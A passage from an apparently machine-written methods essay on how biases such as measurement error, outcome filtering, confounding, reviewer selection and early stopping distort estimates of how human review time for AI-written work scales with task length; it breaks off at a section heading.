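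Shape of Code recommends SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation), which adds extra random error to the lengths and tracks how the slope changes. In the one-to-four-hour example, the slope falls from 0.49 to 0.33 when the added error has the same variance as the original error, and to 0.25 when it has twice that variance. The analyst fits a curve to these slopes and extends it back to zero error, where the slope would be 1 if the curve had the right shape. The analyst also needs the size of the original error, which Shape of Code assumed was 10% for the software data, "a number picked out of thin air". Another Shape of Code post, on how developers' time estimates relate to actual task times, reports that allowing for error made the relationship very close to linear. The error size in that post came from a single experiment, and the author says more data would be needed to know how linear the relationship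 is.

Other corrections assume a ratio between the unknown errors in the two variables. Orthogonal regression assumes the two error variances are equal, and Deming regression needs their ratio. The geometric mean method takes the square root of the product of the exponents from the two regressions. In the simulation this gives √(0.80 × 1.25) = 1, the right answer, because size and effort had equal errors. In the GitHub data it gives √(0.27 × 4.0), or about 1.04, but this isn't evidence that time to merge is proportional to size. The method always returns the ratio of the two variables' spreads, so with these spreads it would have returned about 1.04 for any positive correlation between size and time, however weak.

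Jørgensen and Kitchenham warn that such corrections could easily make the bias worse, because they need information that is hard to collect or assumptions that are hard to check. A more cautious analyst would report the exponent under several assumed error sizes and measure at least some tasks more than once to find out which size is realistic.

### Filtering by outcome

Analysts often remove records that look wrong or unimportant, and this can flatten the slope even if the remaining records are accurate. When Jørgensen and Kitchenham dropped the quarter of simulated projects with the least effort, the slope fell from 0.79 to 0.55. Dropping both the lowest and highest quarters by effort reduced it to 0.32. Selecting projects by measured size did not add to the bias, because it left the average effort at each measured size unchanged.

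The flattening arises because effort thresholds remove different kinds of projects at each end. Most small projects fall below the lower threshold, and those that remain are mainly the ones that took unusually long for their size, so small projects look more laborious than they are. An upper threshold keeps the large projects that went unusually fast, so large projects look less laborious than they are. Real data sets contain such thresholds. For example, the data set in which the two regressions gave opposite, significant results left out all changes and enhancements that needed less than 200 hours of staff time.

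Analysts may be tempted to do the same with review records. Suppose, as in the running example, that the typical review takes 30 minutes for a one-hour task and 100 minutes for an eight-hour task. At each length, half the reviews take half the typical time and half take double, so reviews take 15 or 60 minutes for one-hour tasks and 50 or 200 minutes for eight-hour tasks. The log-log slope of review time against task length is 0.58.

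- If an analyst discards reviews under 20 minutes as too hasty, only the 60-minute reviews remain at one hour, and the slope falls to 0.25.
- If the analyst instead discards reviews over three hours, on the theory that the reviewer left the window open, the slope is also 0.25.
- If the analyst does both, the slope is −0.09, and longer tasks appear to take slightly less time to check.

Removing changes that merged within a minute filters the data on review time, the outcome, and so can bias the slope. A one-minute threshold causes little bias because few real reviews are that short, but a threshold of 10 or 20 minutes would remove many genuine reviews of short tasks. It is safer to exclude changes on other evidence, such as logs showing that no one opened the files. If analysts must exclude very long or very short reviews, they can report the slope with and without them.

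### Variables left out of the regression

The bias from leaving a confound out of the regression can be calculated. Suppose log effort is a + β·log S + c·X, where S is size and X is the omitted variable, and suppose X rises on average by d for each unit increase in log S. Substituting the second relationship into the first gives

fitted exponent = β + c·d.

The fitted exponent is therefore too high if X raises effort and increases with size, or lowers effort and decreases with size. It is too low if X raises effort but decreases with size, or lowers effort but increases with size.

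Jørgensen and Kitchenham illustrate this with data that Desharnais collected in the 1980s. With size alone, the exponent was 0.94. When they added the logarithm of each project's calendar duration, the exponent for size was 0.71 and the coefficient for log duration was 0.37. Log duration rose by 0.62 for each unit of log size, so the formula gives 0.71 + 0.62 × 0.37 = 0.94, the same exponent as with size alone.

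Whether 0.71 is the better estimate depends on why some projects last longer than others. If the reasons are unrelated to size, such as a client who keeps changing the requirements, then duration is a confound and belongs in the regression. But if large projects last longer because they are large, the extra effort that comes with a long duration is an effect of size, and holding duration fixed removes it. In that case, a manager who wants to know what a project ten times as large will cost needs the 0.94. The same question arises in review records when an analyst holds the number of files or revision rounds fixed.

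Adding more variables does not reliably reduce the bias. Jørgensen and Kitchenham list complexity, team size, developers' skill, the client's maturity and tools as further influences on effort. Several of these probably vary with size, and most are hard to measure. They cite a result by the political scientist Kevin Clarke that adding one relevant variable while others are still missing can either increase or reduce the bias. In review data, the most important omitted variable is probably difficulty.

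They conclude that researchers should stop reading b as a measure of how effort scales, and recommend two alternatives. One is to compare in detail how small and large projects divide their time between activities. For reviews, this would mean recording the minutes spent on set-up, reading each part and cross-checking. The other is an experiment in which researchers fix the sizes in advance and assign them at random. This removes most of the error in the size measure and makes it easier to control the omitted variables.

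Fixing lengths in advance also changes the effect of any remaining error. If researchers commission four-hour tasks and the true lengths scatter randomly around four hours, the scatter adds noise to the review times but does not flatten the slope, as long as it is proportionally the same at every target length. The slope is not flattened because the error is in the true lengths and does not widen the spread of the labels. The main limit is scale. Few organisations can pay people to repeat projects of several months, and Jørgensen and Kitchenham caution that researchers may learn little about large projects from small ones.

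## Difficulty that rises with length

Researchers use "difficulty" to mean how hard a task is to do, how hard its parts are to check, or how likely an AI system is to get it wrong. An analyst who wants to add difficulty to a regression of review time on length has to choose the right meaning. Review time depends most directly on how hard the parts are to check, so difficulty here means the time it takes to check each unit of the work.

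### Hard to do, hard to check, likely to fail

Suppose an AI system replaces an outdated function in 400 files, which would take a programmer 40 hours of dull work, and writes a one-page proof that would take a mathematician eight hours to find. A reviewer needs two hours to check the files, at 18 seconds each, and two hours to check the proof's 30 steps, at four minutes each. The migration is five times as long as the proof but takes no longer to check, so a study of only these two tasks would find an exponent of zero. The proof is harder to do, and it takes five times as much review for each hour a person would need to do the task. The AI system may still be more likely to fail on the migration. If it has a 99.9% chance of handling each file correctly, it gets all 400 right in only 67% of attempts.

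Among the issues from METR's own code that Kwa and colleagues studied, the simplest for the maintainers was to add comments to ten Python files. It took them less than five minutes, but AI models failed it in all 30 runs. Knowing the code helped people less with scoring a solution than with resolving an issue. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve an issue, but only about 2.3 times as long to score a solution (8 minutes against 3.5).

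*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer desktop tasks, compares human difficulty with AI failure. It measures human difficulty by the time a skilled person needs, so it can't separate difficulty from length. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for AI agents. Of those that take less than 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard, partly because some required quick reactions, such as closing a moving pop-up window. These percentages are consistent with a group of only nine short tasks, so the 11.1% is probably one task.

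Making a task longer also does not always make an AI system fail. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that builds test tasks from professional documents. After its developers extended six tasks, an AI model reached the right core conclusion in all 12 runs, although a screening step had predicted success rates of 17% to 78%. The same model had constructed the tasks, which may have helped it.

Liang distinguishes a task's novelty, the share of decisions that the AI system cannot predict from what it already knows, from its verifiability, the degree to which a machine can check the result. A routine code refactoring with good tests needs almost no human effort. A standard business report is just as routine, but a person has to read it because no test can show that it is right.

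### Which way the bias goes

The omitted-variable formula from the previous section gives the fitted exponent as β + c·d, where β is the true exponent, c is the effect of one point of difficulty on log review time, and d is the rise in difficulty per unit of log length. Suppose β is 0.8, each point of difficulty adds 25% to review time, and difficulty rises by half a point each time length doubles. Then c = ln 1.25 = 0.223 and d = 0.5/ln 2 = 0.721, so the fitted exponent is 0.8 + 0.161 = 0.96.

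If the long tasks in a collection are the routine ones, d changes sign and the fitted exponent falls to 0.64. The table shows the review time each exponent implies for a 64-hour task if a one-hour task takes 30 minutes to review.

| Long tasks in the collection | Change in difficulty per doubling of length | Fitted exponent | Review of a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to check | +0.5 points | 0.96 | 27.2 hours |
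| Equally hard to check | 0 | 0.80 | 13.9 hours |
| Easier to check | −0.5 points | 0.64 | 7.1 hours |

Each of the three forecasts is right for the collection it comes from, but it is an error to apply it to different work. An organisation whose long tasks are routine would measure an exponent of 0.64 and budget about 7 hours to review a 64-hour task. If it then gave AI systems long tasks that were as hard to check as its short ones, each 64-hour task would take about 14 hours to review.

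In review records, differences in difficulty could plausibly make the slope of review time against task length either flatter or steeper. Organisations probably hand over long tasks first where the work is routine, which would flatten the slope, though this effect would fade as they trusted AI systems with harder work. Kwa and colleagues found that issues that were easier to resolve were generally much quicker to score, which would steepen the slope if longer tasks are harder, but this finding comes from only five issues.

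The upward bias can be large even if review time is proportional to length for any one kind of work. In Liang's simulations, human effort per decision was 0.377 units when 10% of decisions were novel and 0.841 when 30% were. If 10% of decisions were novel in ten-hour tasks and 30% in hundred-hour tasks, effort would grow 22-fold for a tenfold increase in length, which is an exponent of 1.35. The exponent is 1 whenever the share of novel decisions stays fixed. This effort includes specifying and correcting the work as well as checking it.

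### When length itself causes the difficulty

So far, difficulty has been a confound, but long tasks may also be harder to check because they are long. In the interaction model, a reviewer has more to compare each part with as the task grows. If length does make tasks harder to check, difficulty is a mediator, a variable through which length affects review time. Controlling for it then removes part of the effect of length, as controlling for duration can in software projects.

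Controlling for difficulty can remove superlinear growth from the estimate, as the interaction curve illustrates. Without its set-up time, the curve is T = 10L + 0.5L², so checking takes 10 + 0.5L minutes per hour of task. That is 10.5 minutes for a one-hour task, 14 for an eight-hour task and 42 for a 64-hour task, and the log-log slope over these three lengths is 1.33. If an analyst measures difficulty as review minutes per hour of task and adds its logarithm to the regression, the exponent for length becomes 1, because review time equals length times minutes per hour. The control has removed the effect of cross-checking, which was the only reason the curve was superlinear.

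Economists call such a variable a bad control. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) report in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that many economics students are frustrated with how the standard literature evades or mishandles the problem.

Telling whether difficulty is a confound or a mediator takes outside knowledge or a randomised experiment, because the data alone cannot show it. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, gives the example of a data scientist who controls for a variable and gets a precise estimate of zero. If the variable is a mediator, the true effect is 10, and the data scientist cannot detect the mistake from the data. For reviews, it helps to ask whether the work would take less time to check if it were split into separate, shorter tasks. Splitting would remove the extra comparisons that length creates, but it would not make an unfamiliar programming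 language easier to read.

### The total effect and the effect at fixed difficulty

The total effect of length is the change in review time when a task gets longer and everything length affects changes too. The effect at fixed difficulty is the change in review time when length grows but difficulty stays at one chosen level. *EIC (Expert Information Criterion) not AIC* (2020), a guide to choosing statistical models in biology, calls this second effect the controlled direct effect. On the interaction curve above, the exponent is 1.33 for the total effect and 1 at fixed difficulty.

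A staffing forecast needs the total effect of length, because if an organisation moves from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks of the same kind, its reviewers will have to do the extra cross-checking. An exponent of 1 would give a forecast of 672 minutes for a 64-hour task, but the curve gives 2,688. If the mix of work stays the same, the plain slope from past records may be good enough even when long tasks differ in kind from short ones, because future long tasks will differ in the same way.

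Testing a theory of reviewing requires estimating the effect of length at fixed difficulty. For example, Liang's assumption of constant effort per decision implies that review time is proportional to length when all decisions are equally hard to check. An unadjusted slope of 1.33 doesn't refute this, because longer tasks might contain harder decisions. To test whether cross-checking makes review superlinear, an analyst must hold fixed how hard each part is to check on its own, while letting the dependencies between parts grow with length.

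For estimating a total effect, *Regression and Causality* (2020) recommends leaving out mediators and anything they cause, which in a review could include the number of questions a reviewer asks about how the parts fit together. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that it is almost always a bad idea to adjust for variables that the cause of interest may have affected. *Regression and Causality* notes an exception for later variables that do not lie on the path from cause to effect. For example, if work on old code takes longer to do and also tends to go to reviewers who don't know the code, adjusting for the reviewer's familiarity with it removes a confound, even though the organisation assigned the reviewer after the task was finished.

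Difficulty is probably partly a confounder and partly a mediator, in which case the estimated total effect of length is biased whether or not the analysis controls for difficulty. *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (2021) proposes estimating the size of each bias and accepting the smaller. An analyst of review records can at least report the slopes with and without the control. In the example where the slope is 0.96 without the control and 0.80 with it, the total effect is 0.80 if the rise in difficulty comes entirely from the kind of work, 0.96 if it comes entirely from length, and 0.88 if each contributes half.

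However, the total effect of length does not always lie between the two slopes. Suppose length itself adds half a point of difficulty per doubling, but the long tasks come from a kind of work that gets easier by a full point per doubling. Difficulty then falls by a net half point per doubling, and the slope is 0.64 without the difficulty control and 0.80 with it. The total effect is 0.96, which is above both slopes.

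### Controlling for difficulty in existing records

One remedy is to have people rate each task's difficulty and add the rating to the regression. Kwa and colleagues did something similar for AI failure, marking which of 16 "messiness" factors each task had, such as novelty or a limited resource. Each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. A study of review time could use a similar checklist of what makes work slow to check.

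Raters who know a task's length can bias the estimate. Suppose the true exponent is 0.8, unfamiliar code makes a review take 41% longer, and short and long tasks are equally likely to involve unfamiliar code. Raters add one point for unfamiliar code, but they also add half a point for each doubling of length, although longer tasks are no harder to check. A regression without the ratings gives the correct exponent, but controlling for them lowers it to 0.55. This happens because the regression now compares tasks with equal ratings, and among these the shorter ones more often involve unfamiliar code, which slows review.

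Raters who see only a fixed-size excerpt cannot mistake length for difficulty. Their ratings also leave out most dependencies between parts of the task, so controlling for the ratings doesn't remove the time spent cross-checking those parts, which belongs in the total effect of length on review time. But an excerpt can be unrepresentative, and the ratings don't reflect problems with the task as a whole, such as unclear instructions.

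Random error in the ratings weakens the correction. If the error varies as much as true difficulty does among tasks of the same length, the control removes only half the bias, and the fitted exponent in the first example falls from 0.96 to 0.88 instead of 0.80. People who know the work will probably rate it more consistently. When Kwa and colleagues had solutions to METR's issues scored, the correlations between scorers were 88–91% for maintainers and 50–60% for contractors. But maintainers are also the people most likely to recognise a task and know how long it is.

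Comparing only tasks of one type removes the differences between types. Suppose the true exponent is 0.8 for both proofs and migrations, but proofs take four times as long to check as migrations of the same length. If a collection has proofs of 1 and 4 hours and migrations of 16 and 64 hours, a regression on all four tasks gives an exponent of 0.40, while a comparison within either type gives 0.80. But difficulty can still rise with length within a type, and the result may not apply to other types. Each type also covers a narrower range of lengths, which makes attenuation worse. There may be too few tasks of each type, since the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* fall into 21 subcategories, or about five each.

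Comparing parts of the same task removes differences between tasks, because the parts share the same instructions, AI system and usually reviewer. The parts can still differ from each other, for instance if the longest is standard text that the reviewer can skim. This comparison also cannot measure set-up time, which belongs to the task as a whole.

A comparison within tasks also cannot show how cross-checking grows with task length. Suppose the reviewer follows the interaction curve above and records her cross-checking as spread evenly over the hours of work. She then spends 42 minutes on each hour of work in a 64-hour task and 14 minutes on each hour in an eight-hour task. Within either task, a part that is twice as long takes twice as long to review, so the exponent is 1. The extra review time for long tasks appears only in the difference between 14 and 42 minutes, which a comparison within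 tasks does not use.

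## Who reviews the long tasks, and how thoroughly

Review time depends on the reviewer as well as the task, and organisations rarely assign reviewers to tasks at random. Managers may send long work to senior staff because mistakes in it are expensive. Reviewers who choose their own work may take a long item only if they know the subject. Some abandon long reviews and leave no record. When this happens, the recorded times for long tasks come from different reviewers than the times for short ones, or from reviewers who know the subject better.

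### Matching reviewers to tasks

Suppose each reviewer's time is proportional to task length, an exponent of 1. Junior reviewers need 20 minutes for each hour of task length, and seniors need 10. Seniors review 20% of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the 16-hour tasks. The typical (geometric mean) review then takes 17.4 minutes at one hour and 184 minutes at 16 hours. Review time grows 10.6-fold while task length grows 16-fold, so the pooled slope is 0.85 even though every reviewer's exponent is 1.

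The omitted-variable formula gives the same answer. The seniors' share rises by 0.6 between the two lengths, and being senior lowers log review time by ln 2, so the bias is −0.6 × ln 2/ln 16 = −0.15. If seniors took twice as long as juniors because they checked more carefully, the slope would be 1.15. The slope of 0.85 is a fair summary of past reviews, but it would be too low as a forecast once the seniors ran out of time. If long tasks became so common that seniors could take only 20% of them, the typical review of a 16-hour task would take 279 minutes instead of 184.

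Reviewers' choices about which tasks to review can bias the slope in the same way. Suppose a reviewer works twice as fast on code she knows and turns down long reviews of code she doesn't know. She then knows the code in all of her 16-hour reviews but only half of her one-hour reviews, and her own slope is 0.875.

Reviewers who abandon slow reviews filter the data by outcome, just as an analyst does by discarding very long ones. Suppose a typical review takes 10 minutes per hour of task, with half of reviews taking half that time and half taking double. If reviewers finish every review of a one-hour task but abandon three quarters of the slow reviews of 16-hour tasks, the completed reviews have a log-log slope of 0.85 instead of the true slope of 1.

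People review only a small and probably unusual subset of the AI-written code in public records. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. AI agents alone reviewed another 22.6%, and people visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9%. A regression of human review time on length can use at most that 15.9%, and people may have chosen long and short changes to review for different reasons.

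Some records show how reviewers were matched to tasks. Developers at Mozilla can request a review from a named person or from a group. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) compared the two in more than 66,000 changes to the Firefox browser and found that group requests were associated with higher review quality and no noticeable difference in speed. But developers chose which kind of request to send, so the two sets of changes may differ. An analyst who knows each reviewer's experience can at least check whether experienced reviewers get the long tasks. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* collected the necessary measures, including the size of each contribution and the expertise of its reviewers, from the archives of six large projects.

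### Random assignment and within-reviewer comparison

Assigning reviewers to tasks at random removes the link between reviewer seniority and task length. In the example, seniors would take about half of the tasks at both lengths, and the slope would be 1. Random assignment also stops reviewers from saving their long reviews for familiar code.

When random assignment is impossible, an analyst can compare each reviewer's times on shorter and longer tasks. The regression gives every reviewer a separate intercept (a reviewer fixed effect), which accounts for her general speed. The slope then depends only on how each reviewer's time changes with task length. In the example, review time rises from 20 to 320 minutes for juniors and from 10 to 160 for seniors, so both groups have a slope of 1 regardless of the mix of juniors and seniors.

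*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* used this kind of comparison to estimate how much AI tools raised developers' output, comparing each developer's monthly output before and after adoption. Early adopters had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would have attributed that difference to the tools. The study dropped developers with only one or two active months, who offered almost nothing to compare. Similarly, a reviewer who handles only long tasks provides almost no information about the slope. The study's regression for review time adjusts for each change's author but not its reviewer, so it would not remove the bias that arises when senior reviewers take the long tasks.

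Fixed effects remove only what is constant about a reviewer. For the reviewer who accepts long tasks only when she knows the code, comparing her own reviews with each other still gives a slope of 0.875.

### Why tasks need their own effects

Tasks of the same length also differ, and a study with many reviewers can still have very few tasks. A model that allows for both is

log T = α_i + β·log L_j + u_j + e,

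where α_i is the speed of reviewer i, L_j is the length of task j, u_j is how slow that task is to check for its length, and e is whatever else affected that review. The tasks cannot have fixed effects like the reviewers' because each task has only one length, so a free intercept for every task would leave nothing for β to explain. The usual solution is to treat the u_j as random draws from a bell curve whose spread the model estimates. Statisticians call a model with both kinds of effect a mixed model.

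Suppose 40 people each review the same six tasks, three of one hour and three of 16 hours, for a total of 240 reviews. Suppose also that the task effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, a factor of about 1.6, and that the remaining variation is equally large. The standard error of the slope, the typical size of its chance error, is then 0.15. An analyst who treated all 240 reviews as independent would report 0.03. Using 1,000 reviewers instead of 40 would reduce the true standard error only from 0.149 to 0.147, because there would still be three tasks at each length. Spreading the original 240 reviews over 60 tasks, with four reviewers each, would reduce it to about 0.05.

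Leaving out the reviewer effects flattens the estimated slope when fast reviewers take the long tasks, as described above.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared two versions of an AI reviewer. The version that read the code twice found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, while the version that read it once found it in 14 of 24. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance with a probability of 0.017. But the 24 runs covered only eight cases, and correcting for this raised the probability to 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

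Experiments with people have the same structure. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some sections were labelled as written by an AI model, although people had written all the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that different participants saw the same section with and without one, and their model had separate effects for participants and for sections. This is a strong design for estimating the effect of a label, because every section appears in both conditions. But the study had only seven labelled sections, of 2 to 25 lines, so an estimate of how review time grows with length would rest on seven points, however many people took part.

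### When participants avoid an assignment

Random assignment works only if people accept what they are assigned, and METR (2026) describes having trouble with this in its own trial of AI tools. In the first trial, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. Developers listed each task they meant to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developers recorded their time.

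By then many developers did not want to work without AI, and some declined to take part. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some were also less likely to finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks probably added to the problem.

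The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing. The randomisation was sound, but it applied only to the tasks that developers chose to submit. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), assumed high speedups to see how much selection might matter. It found a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% overall in METR's data. This suggests how large the bias might be, but is not an estimate of it.

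Reviewers could do the same in a trial of review time if they could see a task's length before accepting it. It would be safer to recruit reviewers and agree to pay them by the hour before assigning tasks. Researchers should also report how many reviews people refused or abandoned at each length, because the slope is hard to interpret if reviewers finished 95% of the short reviews and 60% of the long ones. The changes METR is considering include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that the researchers choose. It also considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study, but expects that this would worsen selection among developers and detect effects less reliably.

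### Reading speed and errors found

Matching reviewers to tasks, even perfectly, doesn't control how carefully they review. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes on a one-hour task and 40 minutes on a 16-hour task that would take 160 minutes to check properly. Her exponent is 0.5, but it reflects how her thoroughness falls as tasks get longer, not how the time needed for a proper check grows.

If length L is measured in lines of code and review time T grows as L^β, the reading rate L/T grows as L^(1−β). If β is 0.5, a reviewer who reads a 200-line change at 200 lines an hour reads a 3,200-line change at 800 lines an hour. Whether that matters depends on how many errors people miss when they read faster.

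Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers using the Personal Software Process, in which they review their own designs and code and log the results. Review rate was a significant factor in the share of defects removed, in both ordinary regression and mixed models that accounted for developers' ability. At the recommended 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. The developers were checking their own work, which is probably quicker to understand than an AI system's, and their review rates were not randomly assigned.

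A software vendor's case study of code reviews found a similar pattern. According to an article in CM Crossroads, the number of defects found per thousand lines fell sharply once a change exceeded 200 lines. According to Mike Conley's blog summary, the rate was below average in 87% of cases when reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour. This rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. The article gives expected rates of at least 50 per thousand lines for new code but only 20 to 30 for mature code, so the rate could fall by half because the code is older rather than because reviewers rushed.

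Recent work on AI-written code suggests that people are checking it less closely, though it rarely measures how many errors they miss. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the median size of a change rose from 35 lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. A regression of review time on change length across this period would mix the effect of longer changes with that of less thorough review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a decline in human comments per thousand lines, both on changes written with AI and on those written without it, and takes this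 as a sign of reduced attention.

Some evidence directly links missed errors to length or complexity. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites studies in which reviewers paid less attention to the later parts of a change. In the experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, 385 developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. For ordinary reviews, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved.

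Review time is also a poor measure of thoroughness. Khojah and colleagues found that participants looked longer at sections labelled as AI-written, by up to 60% for a 25-line section. The average distance their eyes jumped, which is shorter in detailed reading, did not change. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so the study cannot show whether the extra time was useful.

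### Seeded errors and equal detection

Because the total number of mistakes in a piece of work is usually unknown, researchers plant a known number and count how many the reviewer finds. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used inserted bugs to compare human reviewers, who took a median of 50 minutes per task, with AI reviewers, which caught many more. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and sent every document to all four review conditions, so differences between documents could not explain differences in detection. Three of the nine defects were conflicts with requirements that appeared only in an earlier conversation. Reviewers who had not seen that conversation should miss them, so these defects test whether the scoring credits lucky guesses.

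Seeded errors need to be spread throughout the work, since attention may fade towards the end. Some should be detectable only by comparing two distant parts. Otherwise a reviewer can skip all the cross-checking and still get a full score, and the study will miss the time that might make review superlinear. Reviewers also need instructions to read on after finding an error, because stopping at the first serious one would shorten the review. Using more errors makes the estimated catch rate more precise. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten independent errors and about 5 with 100.

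Researchers can compare review times at the same detection rate. Suppose reviewers working at their own pace take 10 minutes on a one-hour task and find 70% of the errors, but take 80 minutes on a 16-hour task and find 40%. Review time then grows as task length to the power 0.75, before adjusting for the difference in detection. The researchers randomly give other reviewers more time on the long task to find out how long it takes to find 70% of its errors.

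| Task length | Minutes spent | Seeded errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 70% |
| 16 hours | 80 | 40% |
| 16 hours | 160 | 55% |
| 16 hours | 320 | 75% |

Detection reaches 70% between 160 and 320 minutes. Interpolating on a logarithmic time scale puts that point at about 269 minutes, which gives an exponent of 1.19. Without the extra groups, an analyst would have to assume how detection improves with time. If each extra minute found a constant share of the remaining errors, the 80-minute result would imply that detection reaches 70% at 189 minutes, for an exponent of 1.06.

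The study should assign the extra minutes rather than let reviewers choose them. Reviewers who choose to spend longer may be more careful or may be struggling, and either would distort the curve of detection against time.

### Time limits and pay per task

A time limit caps the longest reviews and so flattens the slope. If a proper check takes 10 minutes per hour of task and the limit is 60 minutes, reviewing a one-hour task takes 10 minutes and reviewing a 16-hour task takes 60 instead of 160, which gives a slope of 0.65. Khojah and colleagues allowed up to 10 minutes per file and trimmed the files, which averaged 77 lines, to fit. Reading 77 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 23 minutes. The limit did little to distort a comparison of labels, because it applied equally to both, but in a study of length it would affect mainly the long tasks.

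Paying a fixed fee per review can have the same effect as a stated time limit. A reviewer who earns $50 per review, and could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, has a reason to stop after an hour however long the task is. Hourly pay removes that reason but may encourage reviewers to take longer than they need. If it lengthens reviews by the same proportion at every task length, k rises and β stays the same.

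Researchers can set the limit well above the longest review they expect and record which reviews reach it. If a review is stopped at the limit, its recorded time is only a lower bound on the time the reviewer needed. Statistical models for censored data can use these times, but they depend on an assumption about how long the interrupted reviews would have lasted. In the example, where every review of a 16-hour task stops at 60 minutes, researchers can conclude only that the exponent is at least 0.65.

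## Reviews that stop at the first serious error

Reviewers also practice early stopping, which means ending a review once they find a fatal error, one serious enough by itself to justify rejecting the work. If page three of a 60-page report relies on invented data, the reviewer can send it back without reading page four. A longer task gives an AI system more chances to make a fatal error, so early stopping removes a larger share of the reading from long tasks than from short ones.

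### How early stopping flattens the curve

Suppose a reviewer spends b minutes reading each hour of task length and recognises every fatal error when she reaches it. Suppose also that fatal errors occur at a constant rate of h per hour of task length. The chance that the first s hours of the task contain no fatal error is then e^(−hs).

She reads the stretch at hour s only if everything before it was clean, which has probability e^(−hs). Adding up these probabilities from the start of the task to its end at L gives the average number of hours she reads, (1 − e^(−hL))/h. Her mean review time is therefore

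T = (b/h)(1 − e^(−hL)),

and its local exponent is hL/(e^(hL) − 1). For short tasks the local exponent is close to 1, because she nearly always reads to the end. For long tasks it approaches 0, because she nearly always stops somewhere before the end.

If we set b = 10, leave out the running example's set-up time, and assume the AI system succeeds on half of its four-hour tasks, then e^(−4h) = 0.5. This gives h ≈ 0.173 fatal errors per hour, or about one per 5.8 hours of work.

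| Task length | Chance of no fatal error | Full reading | Mean time with early stopping | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 10 min | 9.2 min | 0.92 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 40 min | 28.9 min | 0.69 |
| 16 hours | 6% | 160 min | 54.1 min | 0.18 |

The time needed to read a task is exactly linear in its length, but the mean review time rises with an exponent of about 0.64 and never exceeds b/h, or 57.7 minutes. A log-log regression on the individual reviews would give an even lower exponent, 0.48, because reviews that end almost immediately have a large influence on a logarithmic scale.

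The apparent exponent also depends on how often the AI system succeeds. If a newer system succeeds on half of its 16-hour tasks, the exponent over the same three lengths rises to 0.89, even though reviewers read exactly as before. An analyst comparing two years of records could mistake this rise for a change in how people review.

### Errors that do not become more frequent

Early stopping leaves the exponent unchanged if failures are equally common at every length. Suppose every piece of work contains exactly one fatal error at a random place. The reviewer finds it halfway through on average, so the mean times are 5, 20 and 80 minutes, half the full reading times, and the exponent is 1. If only 30% of the work contained such an error, the mean would be 85% of the full reading time at every length, and the exponent would still be 1.

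A review that stops at the first serious error resembles a visual search experiment, in which participants look for a target among a varying number of items and researchers measure how much time each extra item adds. If people check items one by one and stop when they find the target, they check about half the items when it is present and all of them when it is absent, so each extra item should add half as much time when the target is present. *Target familiarity and visual working memory do not influence familiarity effect* measured 33.9 milliseconds per item with the target present and 72.4 with it absent, in a search for Chinese characters. In a search by touch, *Haptic search asymmetry does not occur due to different-shaped tactile symbols* found that each extra item added about 2.5 times as much time when the target was absent, partly because people often went over the sheet again to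 make sure it was missing.

The ratio is not always 2. *Comparing Visual Search Efficiency Across Different Facial Characteristics* found ratios mostly near 1.5 in searches among faces, and near 1 when people searched by identity. It suggests that the ratio could be 1.5 because people sometimes give up before checking every face, and near 1 because finding the target may not end the search. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* also cites work that disputes whether people check every item before reporting that the target is absent. Similarly, a reviewer may approve work without reading all of it, or read on after finding a fatal error.

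### How failure grows with length

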